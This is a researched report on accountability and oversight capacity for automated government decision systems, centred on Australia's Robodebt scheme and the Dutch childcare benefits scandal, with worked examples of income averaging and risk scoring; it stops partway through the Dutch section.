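# Automated decision systems in under-resourced public bodies: how accountability fails and what oversight to require

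## Automated decisions in public bodies and the capacity to oversee them

An automated decision system is software that makes an administrative decision about a person, or materially shapes one. Public bodies use them to calculate benefits, issue licences, register births, raise debts and choose whom to investigate. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2001 Australia's parliament allowed computer programs to make social security decisions, and by 2024 officials had identified 46 federal Acts with similar provisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

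Automated decision systems appeal to public bodies because software can apply the same rule to every case in seconds, even where the law is so complex and so often amended that officials are likely to make mistakes. But a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone it covers, faster than complaints can come in. The two failures that dominate the subject are Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Both involved large national agencies, so the term "under-resourced" needs careful definition.

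### Three kinds of system

A rule-based calculator follows steps that people wrote in advance. It might approve a payment if an applicant's identity documents show an age over 18, or compute a fortnightly rate from a formula in an Act. When it goes wrong, somebody has usually misread the law or made a coding mistake, and a person who compares the rules with the statute has a fair chance of finding the error.

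In a data match, an agency compares two sets of records about the same person and acts on the difference. For example, a benefits agency might compare the wages a claimant declared with the wages an employer reported to the tax office, then send a debt notice for the difference, which is roughly how Robodebt worked. Even when the arithmetic is simple, the result depends on whether the two records cover the same person, the same period and the same kind of income.

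A learned risk score is a number that ranks people or claims by their estimated chance of error or fraud. The Dutch tax authority used one. A council could train a model on its past fraud investigations, let the model score each new claim, and send investigators to the highest scores. The model, not a person, derives the scoring rule from the old cases, so the rule may reproduce the habits of the investigators who chose those cases. Some correct claims will always score high, and each is a false flag.

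Real systems often combine the three, but the simple kinds are much more common. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automation in Australia's federal government consists of "relatively simple rules-based systems". *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, through an ombudsman-funded survey of agencies and councils. The 77 state bodies that replied, out of 206, reported 136 systems in use or on the way. Of the 99 that the researchers could classify by technology, 45 involved structured decision-making, which mostly means software that leads an official through set steps. Replies were voluntary, so the count is surely too low.

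Rules written only for AI miss most of what governments automate. New South Wales had an assurance framework for AI, but it did not apply to councils. Only four of the 26 systems that Weatherall and colleagues followed up in detail had gone through it, though it was fairly new at the time. Many public servants also objected to the label "automated decision-making" for what they thought of as workflow or registration software, so even a broader rule can fail if staff don't realise it covers their system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023) warns that simple algorithms can do considerable damage, and that the harms of older ones tend to go unnoticed while new technology gets the attention. Weatherall and colleagues would define the scope by a system's role and its effect on people, whatever the technology. That seems right, since a false debt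 harms the person who receives it whether or not AI was involved.

### What accountability requires

Officials and scholars use the word "accountability" so loosely that Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Writing about the European Union, he proposed a definition narrow enough to test, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, an ombudsman or a journalist.

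Two details of the definition matter for software. First, the consequences need only be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Second, publishing information does not by itself count as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applied this scheme to algorithms in public bodies. She argued that software cannot be the actor and that responsibility stays with the people who build, buy and use it. In practice, these people can be hard to find when a policy team chose the rule, a programmer or an outside company turned it into code, and an official who had no part in either signs the decision letter. Weatherall and colleagues found no consistent, publicly designated person or team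 with full knowledge of the automated systems in any New South Wales government organisation.

A forum can do nothing about a system it doesn't know exists. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, 2026). People who receive an automated decision may not know about the system either.

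Busuioc points out that when software advises and an official decides, a forum has two questions to ask, namely how the software reached its result and what the official did with it. Even the programmers of a learned model may be unable to explain a particular output. Rule-based systems should be easier to explain, but some New South Wales bodies withheld information about theirs, citing commercial confidentiality. An official who merely signed off on the software's result has no meaningful answer to the second question.

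Consequences tend to come late. The usual remedy is an appeal, which somebody has to bring, and which may correct one decision while the faulty rule goes on producing others. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that Robodebt could cause considerable harm before complaints and appeals stopped it. A Dutch case moved faster. In June 2023 the education minister halted a fraud-detection algorithm at the student finance agency after journalists investigated possible discrimination. The agency should have been able to do that investigation itself, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority took the episode as evidence that internal checks in government were not yet robust enough to rely on.

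### The parts of oversight capacity

A public body cannot explain a system that nobody inside it understands, or correct one that it has no power to change. Oversight capacity is the staff, skills, time, data access, legal authority and bargaining power that a public body needs to specify, test, review, correct and stop a system. Splitting this capacity into five parts helps because a public body can be strong in one and have almost none of another.

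**Legal capacity** means having a lawyer check the design against the statute while the design can still be changed. Almost all of the 26 systems that Weatherall and colleagues followed up had technical, policy and user input at the design stage, but fewer than half had legal input.

**Technical capacity** means having people who can run the system on cases with known answers, trace where its data come from and find out why a result is wrong. These people need access to the data and the rules, as well as the skill to use them. In the same follow-up, accuracy testing was common, while privacy and risk assessments were less common.

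**Operational capacity** is mostly the time officials have to review each case. The Attorney-General's Department describes arrangements in which a computer recommends a decision and an official approves it without analysing the case themselves. An official who must clear 200 cases in a working day has a little over two minutes for each, and will probably approve recommendations this way whatever the procedure manual requires.

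**Contractual capacity** is the ability to get information and corrections from a vendor, the outside company that builds, supplies or runs the system. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or around AI in British public services. One described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent" and said they cannot be sure of a timely response when they send feedback.

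**Authority to stop** covers an official's power to replace the system's result in a single case, called an override, and the power to suspend the system altogether. Under Australia's aged care assessment tool, mandatory since November 2025, human assessors visit the person and collect the data, but iTnews reported that they could not override the level of support the tool assigned. More training would not have removed that limit, because the authority to change a result is separate from the skill to assess a case.

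The capacity to oversee automated decisions is only partly a matter of money. In the Local Government Association's *Local government data capacity and capability*, a survey from late 2024, councils named lack of funds most often as a barrier to improving their data work, at 73 per cent of respondents, compared with 71 per cent for old systems and 67 per cent for too few data professionals. But researchers at Heriot-Watt University reported in *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025* that several smaller councils did much better than expected and some well-resourced ones did worse. This result is only suggestive, because the study measured readiness to adopt AI rather than the ability to check it, and relied on questionnaires completed by senior managers.

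A small body can also borrow expertise. Eichler (2026), in *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*, noted that Scottish councils in the same study benefited from coordinated national programmes. Weatherall and colleagues suggest model policies and central advice for organisations without their own lawyers. Councils could also share testers or negotiate jointly with vendors. Time and authority are harder to borrow, because a central team cannot easily review thousands of local cases, and only legislation or senior management can give an official the right to switch a system off. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on municipal AI, warns that a governance scheme that assumes extensive in-house expertise risks tokenism or non-compliance. It proposes scaling the duties to the stakes, with documentation and periodic review for low-impact internal tools and special authorisation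 for systems that affect people's rights.

### Why the capacity runs short

Published figures count all digital and data staff, most of whom run networks, websites and records systems, so the figures overstate how many people could check an automated decision. Even so, they are low. According to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), digital and data roles make up 2 per cent of local government headcount, against a benchmark of 4 per cent. The four largest operational departments, which include the tax authority and the benefits ministry, also fall short, averaging 5 per cent against a benchmark of 6. In the review's survey of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations, only 28 per cent thought their organisation had enough in-house capability to monitor and drive the performance of its suppliers. Internationally, the Global Government Forum's *Hidden challenges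 and strategies for success* gives a typical range of 4 to 8 per cent of the civil service, and as little as 1 per cent in some governments, though definitions vary a good deal.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) counted 7,876 digital staff in the federal public service in 2024. The DTA's *2025 APS Digital Workforce Insights Report* projects a gap of 8,190 people by 2030, made up of 3,944 extra posts if the workforce keeps growing at 7 per cent a year and 4,246 replacements for people who retire or leave. This projection extrapolates past growth, so it is weak evidence of how many staff the work requires. The evidence for a present shortage is stronger, since 71 per cent of agencies reported critical gaps in digital skills. The staff are also unevenly spread, with 23 per cent in a single agency.

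Pay is the most obvious cause. A technical architect in the British public sector earns 35 per cent less than a private-sector counterpart, a difference of about £30,000 a year, and half of all digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22 per cent in 2019. Limits on headcount then push managers towards contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent employees and take what they have learned with them when they go. Pay may matter more for hiring than for keeping people. The DTA found that 58 per cent of digital staff felt fairly paid, and that only 11 per cent of those who wanted to leave were after higher pay. (The people who mind most about the salary presumably never applied.)

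Budgets are another cause. Agencies usually budget for automation as a saving. The UK government puts the potential gain from full digitisation at over £45 billion a year, partly from automating manual tasks and reducing fraud. Oversight must be funded for as long as the system runs, and British public bodies find running costs harder to fund than new projects. Only one in five respondents thought the funding model allowed them to invest in digital services and run them effectively. Few governments check whether the savings arrived. According to the OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale*, one member country in four conducts cost-benefit analysis of completed digital projects. Without that check, agencies can easily count the savings before they work out the cost of oversight, and the habit is hard to detect, though this evidence doesn't prove that it happens.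 The pressure to economise also affects what agencies buy. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) links the spread of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the same austerity that brought in earlier algorithmic tools. Most welfare systems cannot afford to build such tools, so they acquire them from companies, which can leave the agency the weaker party.

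Automation can also reduce the expertise needed to check it, such as an experienced caseworker's ability to notice when a result looks wrong for a particular person. The Attorney-General's Department lists the de-skilling of human decision-makers among the risks, and an Australian advisory council had raised the same point in 2004. Weatherall and colleagues fear that organisations will be tempted to replace staff who know the work with operators who know only the system. These warnings do not rest on measurements, but if they are right, the lost expertise would be hard to rebuild, because people learn to judge cases by deciding them.

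Finally, the available staff must cover many systems at once. Five metropolitan councils in New South Wales reported 46 automated systems between them, about nine each. The load is growing. The MJ reported in *AI use increases but barriers remain* that the share of English councils using no AI fell from 19 per cent in the Local Government Association's previous annual survey to 11 per cent in its *State of the sector* (2025). Some of the growth comes from vendors adding predictive or text-generating features, sometimes switched on by default, to software that a council already owns. A team that reviews systems only when it buys them will miss these features.

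## Checking that the decision is lawful: Australia's Robodebt

A public body can do only what the law allows, so the first task in automating a decision is to identify the legal power for each step the software will take. A lawyer can do most of this before anyone writes code. Robodebt had no legal power for its central step, and some of the officials involved knew that before the scheme began.

Australia's federal government ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits that it thought people had received in error. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. The fullest account of the dealings between the two departments comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by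 Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

### From a year's income to a debt

Many Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases the payment for a fortnight on the income of that fortnight. Somebody with irregular work therefore gets help in the weeks without any. Tax records are coarser, because an employer could report a worker's pay as a single total for the financial year. The overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the scheme turned such totals into debts:

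1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the pay that employers had reported for each person.
2. Software compared it with the income the person had declared while on benefit.
3. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the person, asking them to go online and confirm or correct the tax-office figure.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the figure, the software divided it evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. This is income averaging.
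5. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the averaged amount were the person's real income. The differences added up to a debt, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.
6. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or demanded repayments. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and could seize their tax refunds.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage. But suppose, using invented figures, that a person earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year with no earnings, on a benefit of $550 a fortnight. The benefit rules ignore the first $150 of income in a fortnight (the free area) and cut the payment by 50 cents for every dollar above that (the taper). The person's income for the year is $19,500, an average of $750 a fortnight.

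| Each fortnight on benefit | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $750 |
| Income above the free area | $0 | $600 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $300 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $250 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $300 |

Over 13 fortnights the department would allege a debt of $300 × 13 = $3,900, more than half of the $7,150 that the person received. A 10 per cent penalty would bring it to $4,290. The person actually owes nothing. Everyone in this example reported honestly and the software calculated correctly, so a check of the data or the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The error is assuming that a person's earnings in a particular fortnight can be worked out from their annual income.

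The case of Deanna Amato, a student in Melbourne, followed the same pattern. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned $24,811 from a café in the 2011–12 financial year and claimed a student payment for the last few months of it. The department divided her pay by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. It used this figure instead of her declared income and concluded that she owed $2,924.28, plus a $291.10 penalty. It sent its letters to an address she had left in 2014, then took her $1,709.87 tax refund. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019.

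After Amato sued, the department used its legal powers to request information from her employer and her bank. The employer answered within a week. The new calculation showed an overpayment of $1.48 in one fortnight and underpayments totalling $486.64 in two others. The department could have asked the employer before it raised the debt.

### The checks that the department removed

Human Services already matched its data with the tax office's before Robodebt. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more precise pay details.

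Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. That was nearly 290,000 a year, about 14 times as many as before. The department could not review so many by hand, so it treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. To keep staff costs down, officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to recipients.

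The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. The Cabinet proposal put the gross savings from the 866,857 reviews at $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 a review. The Royal Commission thought the reasoning behind such figures unsound, because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment and the old manual reviews had probably already caught most of the money. The savings never reached the promised level, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

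Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who gave no better information. They should have known from their own trials in 2015 that it would be the usual result, because about 60 per cent of the people they tried to contact did not respond. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The department restored some human involvement in 2017, but Amato's file shows how little this achieved. A compliance officer looked through her records and telephoned her twice in two days before raising the debt. Under the procedure manual, the officer could rely on the income she had reported at the time only if they could verify it in conversation with her. If the calls failed, the officer had to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough. In 2019 another officer doing a quality check noticed a wrong start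 date and cut the debt to $2,504.42, but left the averaging in place. Both officers seem to have followed the manual, which was wrong in law.

### Where the legal powers ran out

Averaging could be lawful, and before Robodebt officials used it occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed or other evidence suggested regular pay. The Federal Court eventually declared debts invalid only where the department had relied on averaged tax data alone, with no evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate. So a lawyer reviewing the design in 2014 needed to ask only whether the department would have that evidence, and for most people it plainly would not. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report on the scheme, told the ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings and that "we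 have known this for a long time".

The same exercise would have exposed gaps at other steps. The table lists the legal requirements, based on the Royal Commission's overview and the Amato case.

| Step | What the law required | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | A formal notice under the Social Security (Administration) Act, if the person had to answer | Wrote "You need to tell us" without issuing such a notice |
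| Set the income for a fortnight | Evidence of income in that fortnight | Divided a longer period's pay evenly |
| Raise a debt | Proof that the person had received too much | Relied on the averaged figure when the person had not disproved it |
| Add a penalty | Evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income | Added it when the person supplied no income details |
| Take a tax refund | A debt that the person legally owed | Took refunds to pay averaged debts |

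The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the demand letters or the penalty. But several people raised the legal problem with averaging before the scheme began.

### Five years of warnings

Compliance staff at Human Services set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014. They wrote that legislation was not a barrier, because a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they had completely misunderstood the section, which allowed a form of averaging only in circumstances it listed. The two officials mainly responsible were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew of their mistake at the time.

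In 2014, Human Services also compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed. This figure does not measure the size or direction of the differences, but it was a strong reason not to use averaging as proof of a debt.

In late 2014 Social Services asked its lawyers about the plan. They advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 an official passed the advice to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, in firmer terms, which she later agreed were "unequivocal", and Human Services received a list of objections from her department. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, noted that there was no evidence that Human Services received the 2014 advice when the lawyers first gave it.

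Human Services responded by rewriting the proposal. An official removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" and the reference to new legislation from the draft brief. Social Services had the legal warning restored. The final brief therefore said that the law would have to change, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February 2015.

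Eleven days later, a draft of the Cabinet submission stated that no legislation was needed. The final version said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", which was false. A Cabinet committee approved the submission on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The honest course would have been to ask parliament to change retrospectively what people had been entitled to years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

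After the scheme went online, it grew in September 2016 from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas the press was reporting many cases of people with obviously wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had none, although it had been using averaging in this way for 18 months. The Royal Commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had work on the advice stopped because she feared it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

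#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman had begun his own inquiry that month, partly into whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services gave his office a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who thought the department could rely on averaging "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no statute or case, and the Royal Commission later found that pressure from others had influenced the advice.

When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier legal opinions, officials handed over the 2014 advice but claimed that its objection no longer applied, because Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax-office figure. The plan had included that opportunity from the start. Officials withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown this. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation.

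The deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. By then the Ombudsman's office had two contradictory opinions, and the one that favoured the scheme cited no law. An independent legal opinion would probably have exposed the problem. In her preface, Holmes included the Ombudsman among the institutional checks that had failed to hinder the scheme.

#### The tribunal's rulings

Meanwhile, people were winning appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Tribunal offered merits review, which means it could make a new decision as well as check whether the original was lawful. In March 2017 one of its members, Professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to take part in the hearing and sent it specific legal questions. The department did not take part, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered.

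Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to Royal Commission totals cited in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). The department never appealed a ruling against it. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so each loss affected only one debt and later applicants did not learn of it. An appeal to the second tier would usually have produced a published decision. In May 2018, one recommendation against appealing gave the reason that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

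The department defended its position by pointing out that tribunal members did not all agree. This was true, but an agency that wanted to know the law could have appealed one of the cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge in a later class action, who thought the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or testing them in court.

#### The Federal Court

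Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* recounts that Human Services eventually referred an adverse tribunal ruling to Social Services, in May 2018, which then sought outside legal advice. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, another Melbourne woman, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. A government solicitor advised that the scheme was probably unlawful. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), the department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling, and continued the scheme for months.

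The government had less room to delay in Amato's case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the department told staff to stop raising debts on averaged tax data alone, in an email quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). Later that month, almost exactly five years after the first legal advice, the government conceded the case. The court made orders that both sides had agreed to, which stated that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed the alleged amount. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful.

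### The number of people and the sums

Press figures for Robodebt vary, and the best source is the judgment approving the class-action settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each, and had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The class action covered about 648,000 people, but officials had worked out the debts of about 202,000 of them from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the judgment (2021). The 648,000 figure therefore overstates how many people received an averaged debt.

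### What the inquiries found

Murphy was not persuaded that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that they should have known averaging was unreliable, but that the material before him contained little to prove actual knowledge. He added that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He was approving a settlement, so the parties had never argued the question at trial.

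Two years later the Royal Commission, which had thousands of internal documents and the power to question witnesses, reached a harsher view. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services who had helped to word the Cabinet submission, had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Campbell had known the submission was misleading and kept quiet, and that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because his earlier brief had warned that the law must change and he did not ask why the warning had disappeared.

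Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Commission's report, found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, Campbell, the Social Services official Catherine Halbert, and the chief lawyer at Human Services, Annette Musolino. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation, because key admissions they and others made to the Commission are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

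The anti-corruption commission's decision to clear the four does not overturn the Royal Commission's criticism of how they handled the legal warnings, because an official can do the job badly without meeting the statutory definition of corruption. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether particular acts in 2015, 2017 and 2018 met that definition. It applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, with the extra caution that Australian courts require for grave allegations.

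### Advice that nobody had to follow

Robodebt is hard to explain as a shortage of expertise, because Social Services and Human Services both had legal capacity, but the people who provided it had no authority to stop the system. Lawyers at Social Services identified the central problem months before the scheme began, and the department's policy staff agreed with them. Human Services had its own legal division, and one of its compliance officers, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017.

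Part of the failure, however, was a capacity problem in the ordinary sense, because a routine check was missing. Human Services, which would run the scheme, did not ask for legal advice. The advice came from the other department. The original error was also a plain misreading of a statute by people without legal training. Had Human Services been obliged to get a written opinion in June 2014, the idea might have been dropped while it was still an internal minute, before ministers had announced savings and officials had tied their careers to it.

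But this explanation covers only the first few months. Human Services had the objections in writing from January 2015, and more lawyers would only have produced more objections. Social Services could object but not veto, Human Services controlled the draft, and the minister's officials knew he wanted savings. When in-house lawyers at Human Services tried to justify averaging in 2017, they found only weak arguments. The Royal Commission criticised Musolino for not telling the executives in writing that the arguments were weak, and for not advising them to seek an independent opinion. It inferred that she knew they did not want to hear this.

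Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations try to stop people from blocking legal advice that inconveniences them. Every budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on the point. It should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, has reviewed and agreed with that advice. Departments should not leave a legal opinion in draft for more than three months without recording why. The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the recommended improvements to the budget process were in place.

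Rules like these work less well against deliberate concealment. If an official leaves averaging out of the description given to lawyers, the lawyers may find no legal problem because they are assessing a different scheme. The Ombudsman was misled in a similar way when he received a legal opinion without the instructions given to the lawyers who wrote it. Anyone who receives legal advice should therefore also receive those instructions.

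Unlike the two federal departments, a small council may have no lawyer who knows benefits law, in which case its first problem is getting any advice at all. Robodebt doesn't show that authority can replace expertise, but it does suggest that a council wastes money on a legal opinion if the manager who wants the system can set that opinion aside.

### Questions to answer in writing before automating

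A small public body could answer these questions in a few pages, signed by a named lawyer and the senior official accountable for the system. Each question corresponds to a point where someone could have stopped Robodebt.

1. **Which section of which Act permits each step?** The list should cover obtaining the data, demanding information, calculating the amount, adding a penalty and collecting the money. "We have always done it this way" is not an answer, even if it is true.
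2. **What fact does the law require, and over what period?** If the law asks about a fortnight and the data describe a year, the body needs other evidence or a different design.
3. **Who has to prove the fact, and what happens if the person does not reply?** The answer should include an estimate of how many people will not reply, taken from a trial.
4. **What did the lawyers know about the system when they advised?** The body should keep their instructions with the opinion and ask again if the design changes.
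5. **Has any lawyer or official disagreed?** The people approving the system should see the objection in its author's own words, alongside the reply.
6. **Who can refuse permission to start?** This person should not depend on the project's savings for a budget or a promotion.
7. **Who will read the appeal decisions, and what must they do after a loss?** If a tribunal rejects the method itself, the body should change the method or appeal by a fixed date, and stop using it on new cases in the meantime.

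## Specifying what the system decides: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Even when each step of a system is lawful, a public body has to write a specification of what the software should look for, which data it may use and what happens to the people it flags. Without one, programmers and investigators make these choices as they go along, and a reviewer has nothing to compare the system with.

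Robodebt applied one calculation to everybody, so a page or two could have described it. The Dutch tax authority's software was harder to describe because it used a learned risk score to rank parents' claims for childcare benefit. Many families lost their money through fraud investigations that people ran and through a repayment rule that was older than the software, though accounts of the scandal often blame the software for all of the harm.

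### How small errors became large debts

The Netherlands has had its childcare benefit since 2005. Toeslagen ("benefits"), a department of the tax authority, pays it, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state reimburses up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for low-income families and about a third for high-income families. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution.

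Parents estimate their income, and Toeslagen pays them an advance based on that estimate. After the year ends, it calculates the true entitlement and recovers any excess. A pay rise can therefore put a careful parent in debt. Van Nispen (2024), the chair of a parliamentary inquiry, said when presenting its report that this design had shifted large financial risks onto the public. Until 2011 Toeslagen also had such poor IT that it sometimes verified a claim five years after awarding it, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an earlier inquiry.

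Most debts of this kind would have been manageable, but the ruinous ones came from what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach. If officials found an error, such as a missing signature on the childcare contract or a parent's contribution not paid in full, they could set the benefit for the whole year to zero, and the parent then had to repay everything received. The table uses invented figures for two families who each had childcare costs of €12,000 in a year and failed to pay €300 of their contribution.

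| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs reimbursed | 96% | One-third |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €4,000 |
| Repayment in proportion to the unpaid €300 | €288 | €100 |
| Repayment under all-or-nothing | €11,520 | €4,000 |

The rule multiplies the debt by 40 for both families. But the poorer family owes nearly three times as much as the richer one for the same €300, because it had received more help.

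A further label made the debts harder to pay. If officials thought a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €480 a month for the poorer family. They could seize a car or force the sale of a home. Amnesty International reports that for parents already marked as fraudsters, Toeslagen applied this label by default once the debt passed €3,000. The all-or-nothing rule could easily push a debt past that threshold.

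Officials had little room to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because Toeslagen had so many benefits to pay that it needed to process them mechanically.

### What the risk classification model did

Toeslagen introduced its risk classification model in 2013. That spring the press had exposed a gang that brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected housing and healthcare benefits in their names. Ministers wanted tougher checks on all benefits, not only those two.

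The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how Toeslagen used applicants' nationality. The regulator's investigators visited Toeslagen's offices twice, examined the computer systems and obtained eight of the model's scorecards.

About 583,000 households received the benefit, too many for officials to check each one, so Toeslagen used a model to choose which cases they would check. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, producing a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month the software scored all new applications and changes from 0 to 1, and officials manually checked the 100 with the highest scores.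 Toeslagen also said that in principle it checked everything above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below that, which suggests that fewer than 100 a month usually scored above 0.8.

The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. They could withhold the payment and ask the parent for documents, but they had no specific doubt to raise. Amnesty International found that parents who asked which evidence was missing often got no answer. The secrecy of the score cannot fully explain this, since officials also refused to explain objections they had raised themselves. But it meant that nobody handling the file could have told a parent why the software had picked it.

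The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that the model's purpose was to catch errors at the advance stage, before they grew into large repayments. An early check could help a parent who had overestimated their entitlement. But the model's target was an "incorrect" application, which could mean either an honest mistake or deliberate fraud. The House of Representatives found that under political pressure the tax authority too easily treated errors as fraud. A specification that separated the two would have made it harder to use a model meant to prevent mistakes to search for offenders.

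#### Nationality as an indicator

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Non-Dutch applicants received a higher score, though the director said this alone could not put someone at the top of the list. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

In a scorecard from May 2018, one value of the nationality indicator was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. A missing or unknown nationality also scored 8. Since non-Dutch citizenship raised the risk score, the model presumably treated people with no recorded nationality as foreigners. Programmers have to give missing data some value, and a specification should state which value, because gaps in the records are often the agency's own fault.

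Nationality is relevant to eligibility because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. The regulator objected that the indicator was cruder than this legal condition. A Spanish parent registered with a Dutch municipality has the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent, but the system scored the Spanish parent as a higher risk. The regulator proposed an indicator based on whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or a non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit. Because this less intrusive indicator was available, using citizenship alone was unlawful. It was also discriminatory, because the difference in treatment had no objective justification.

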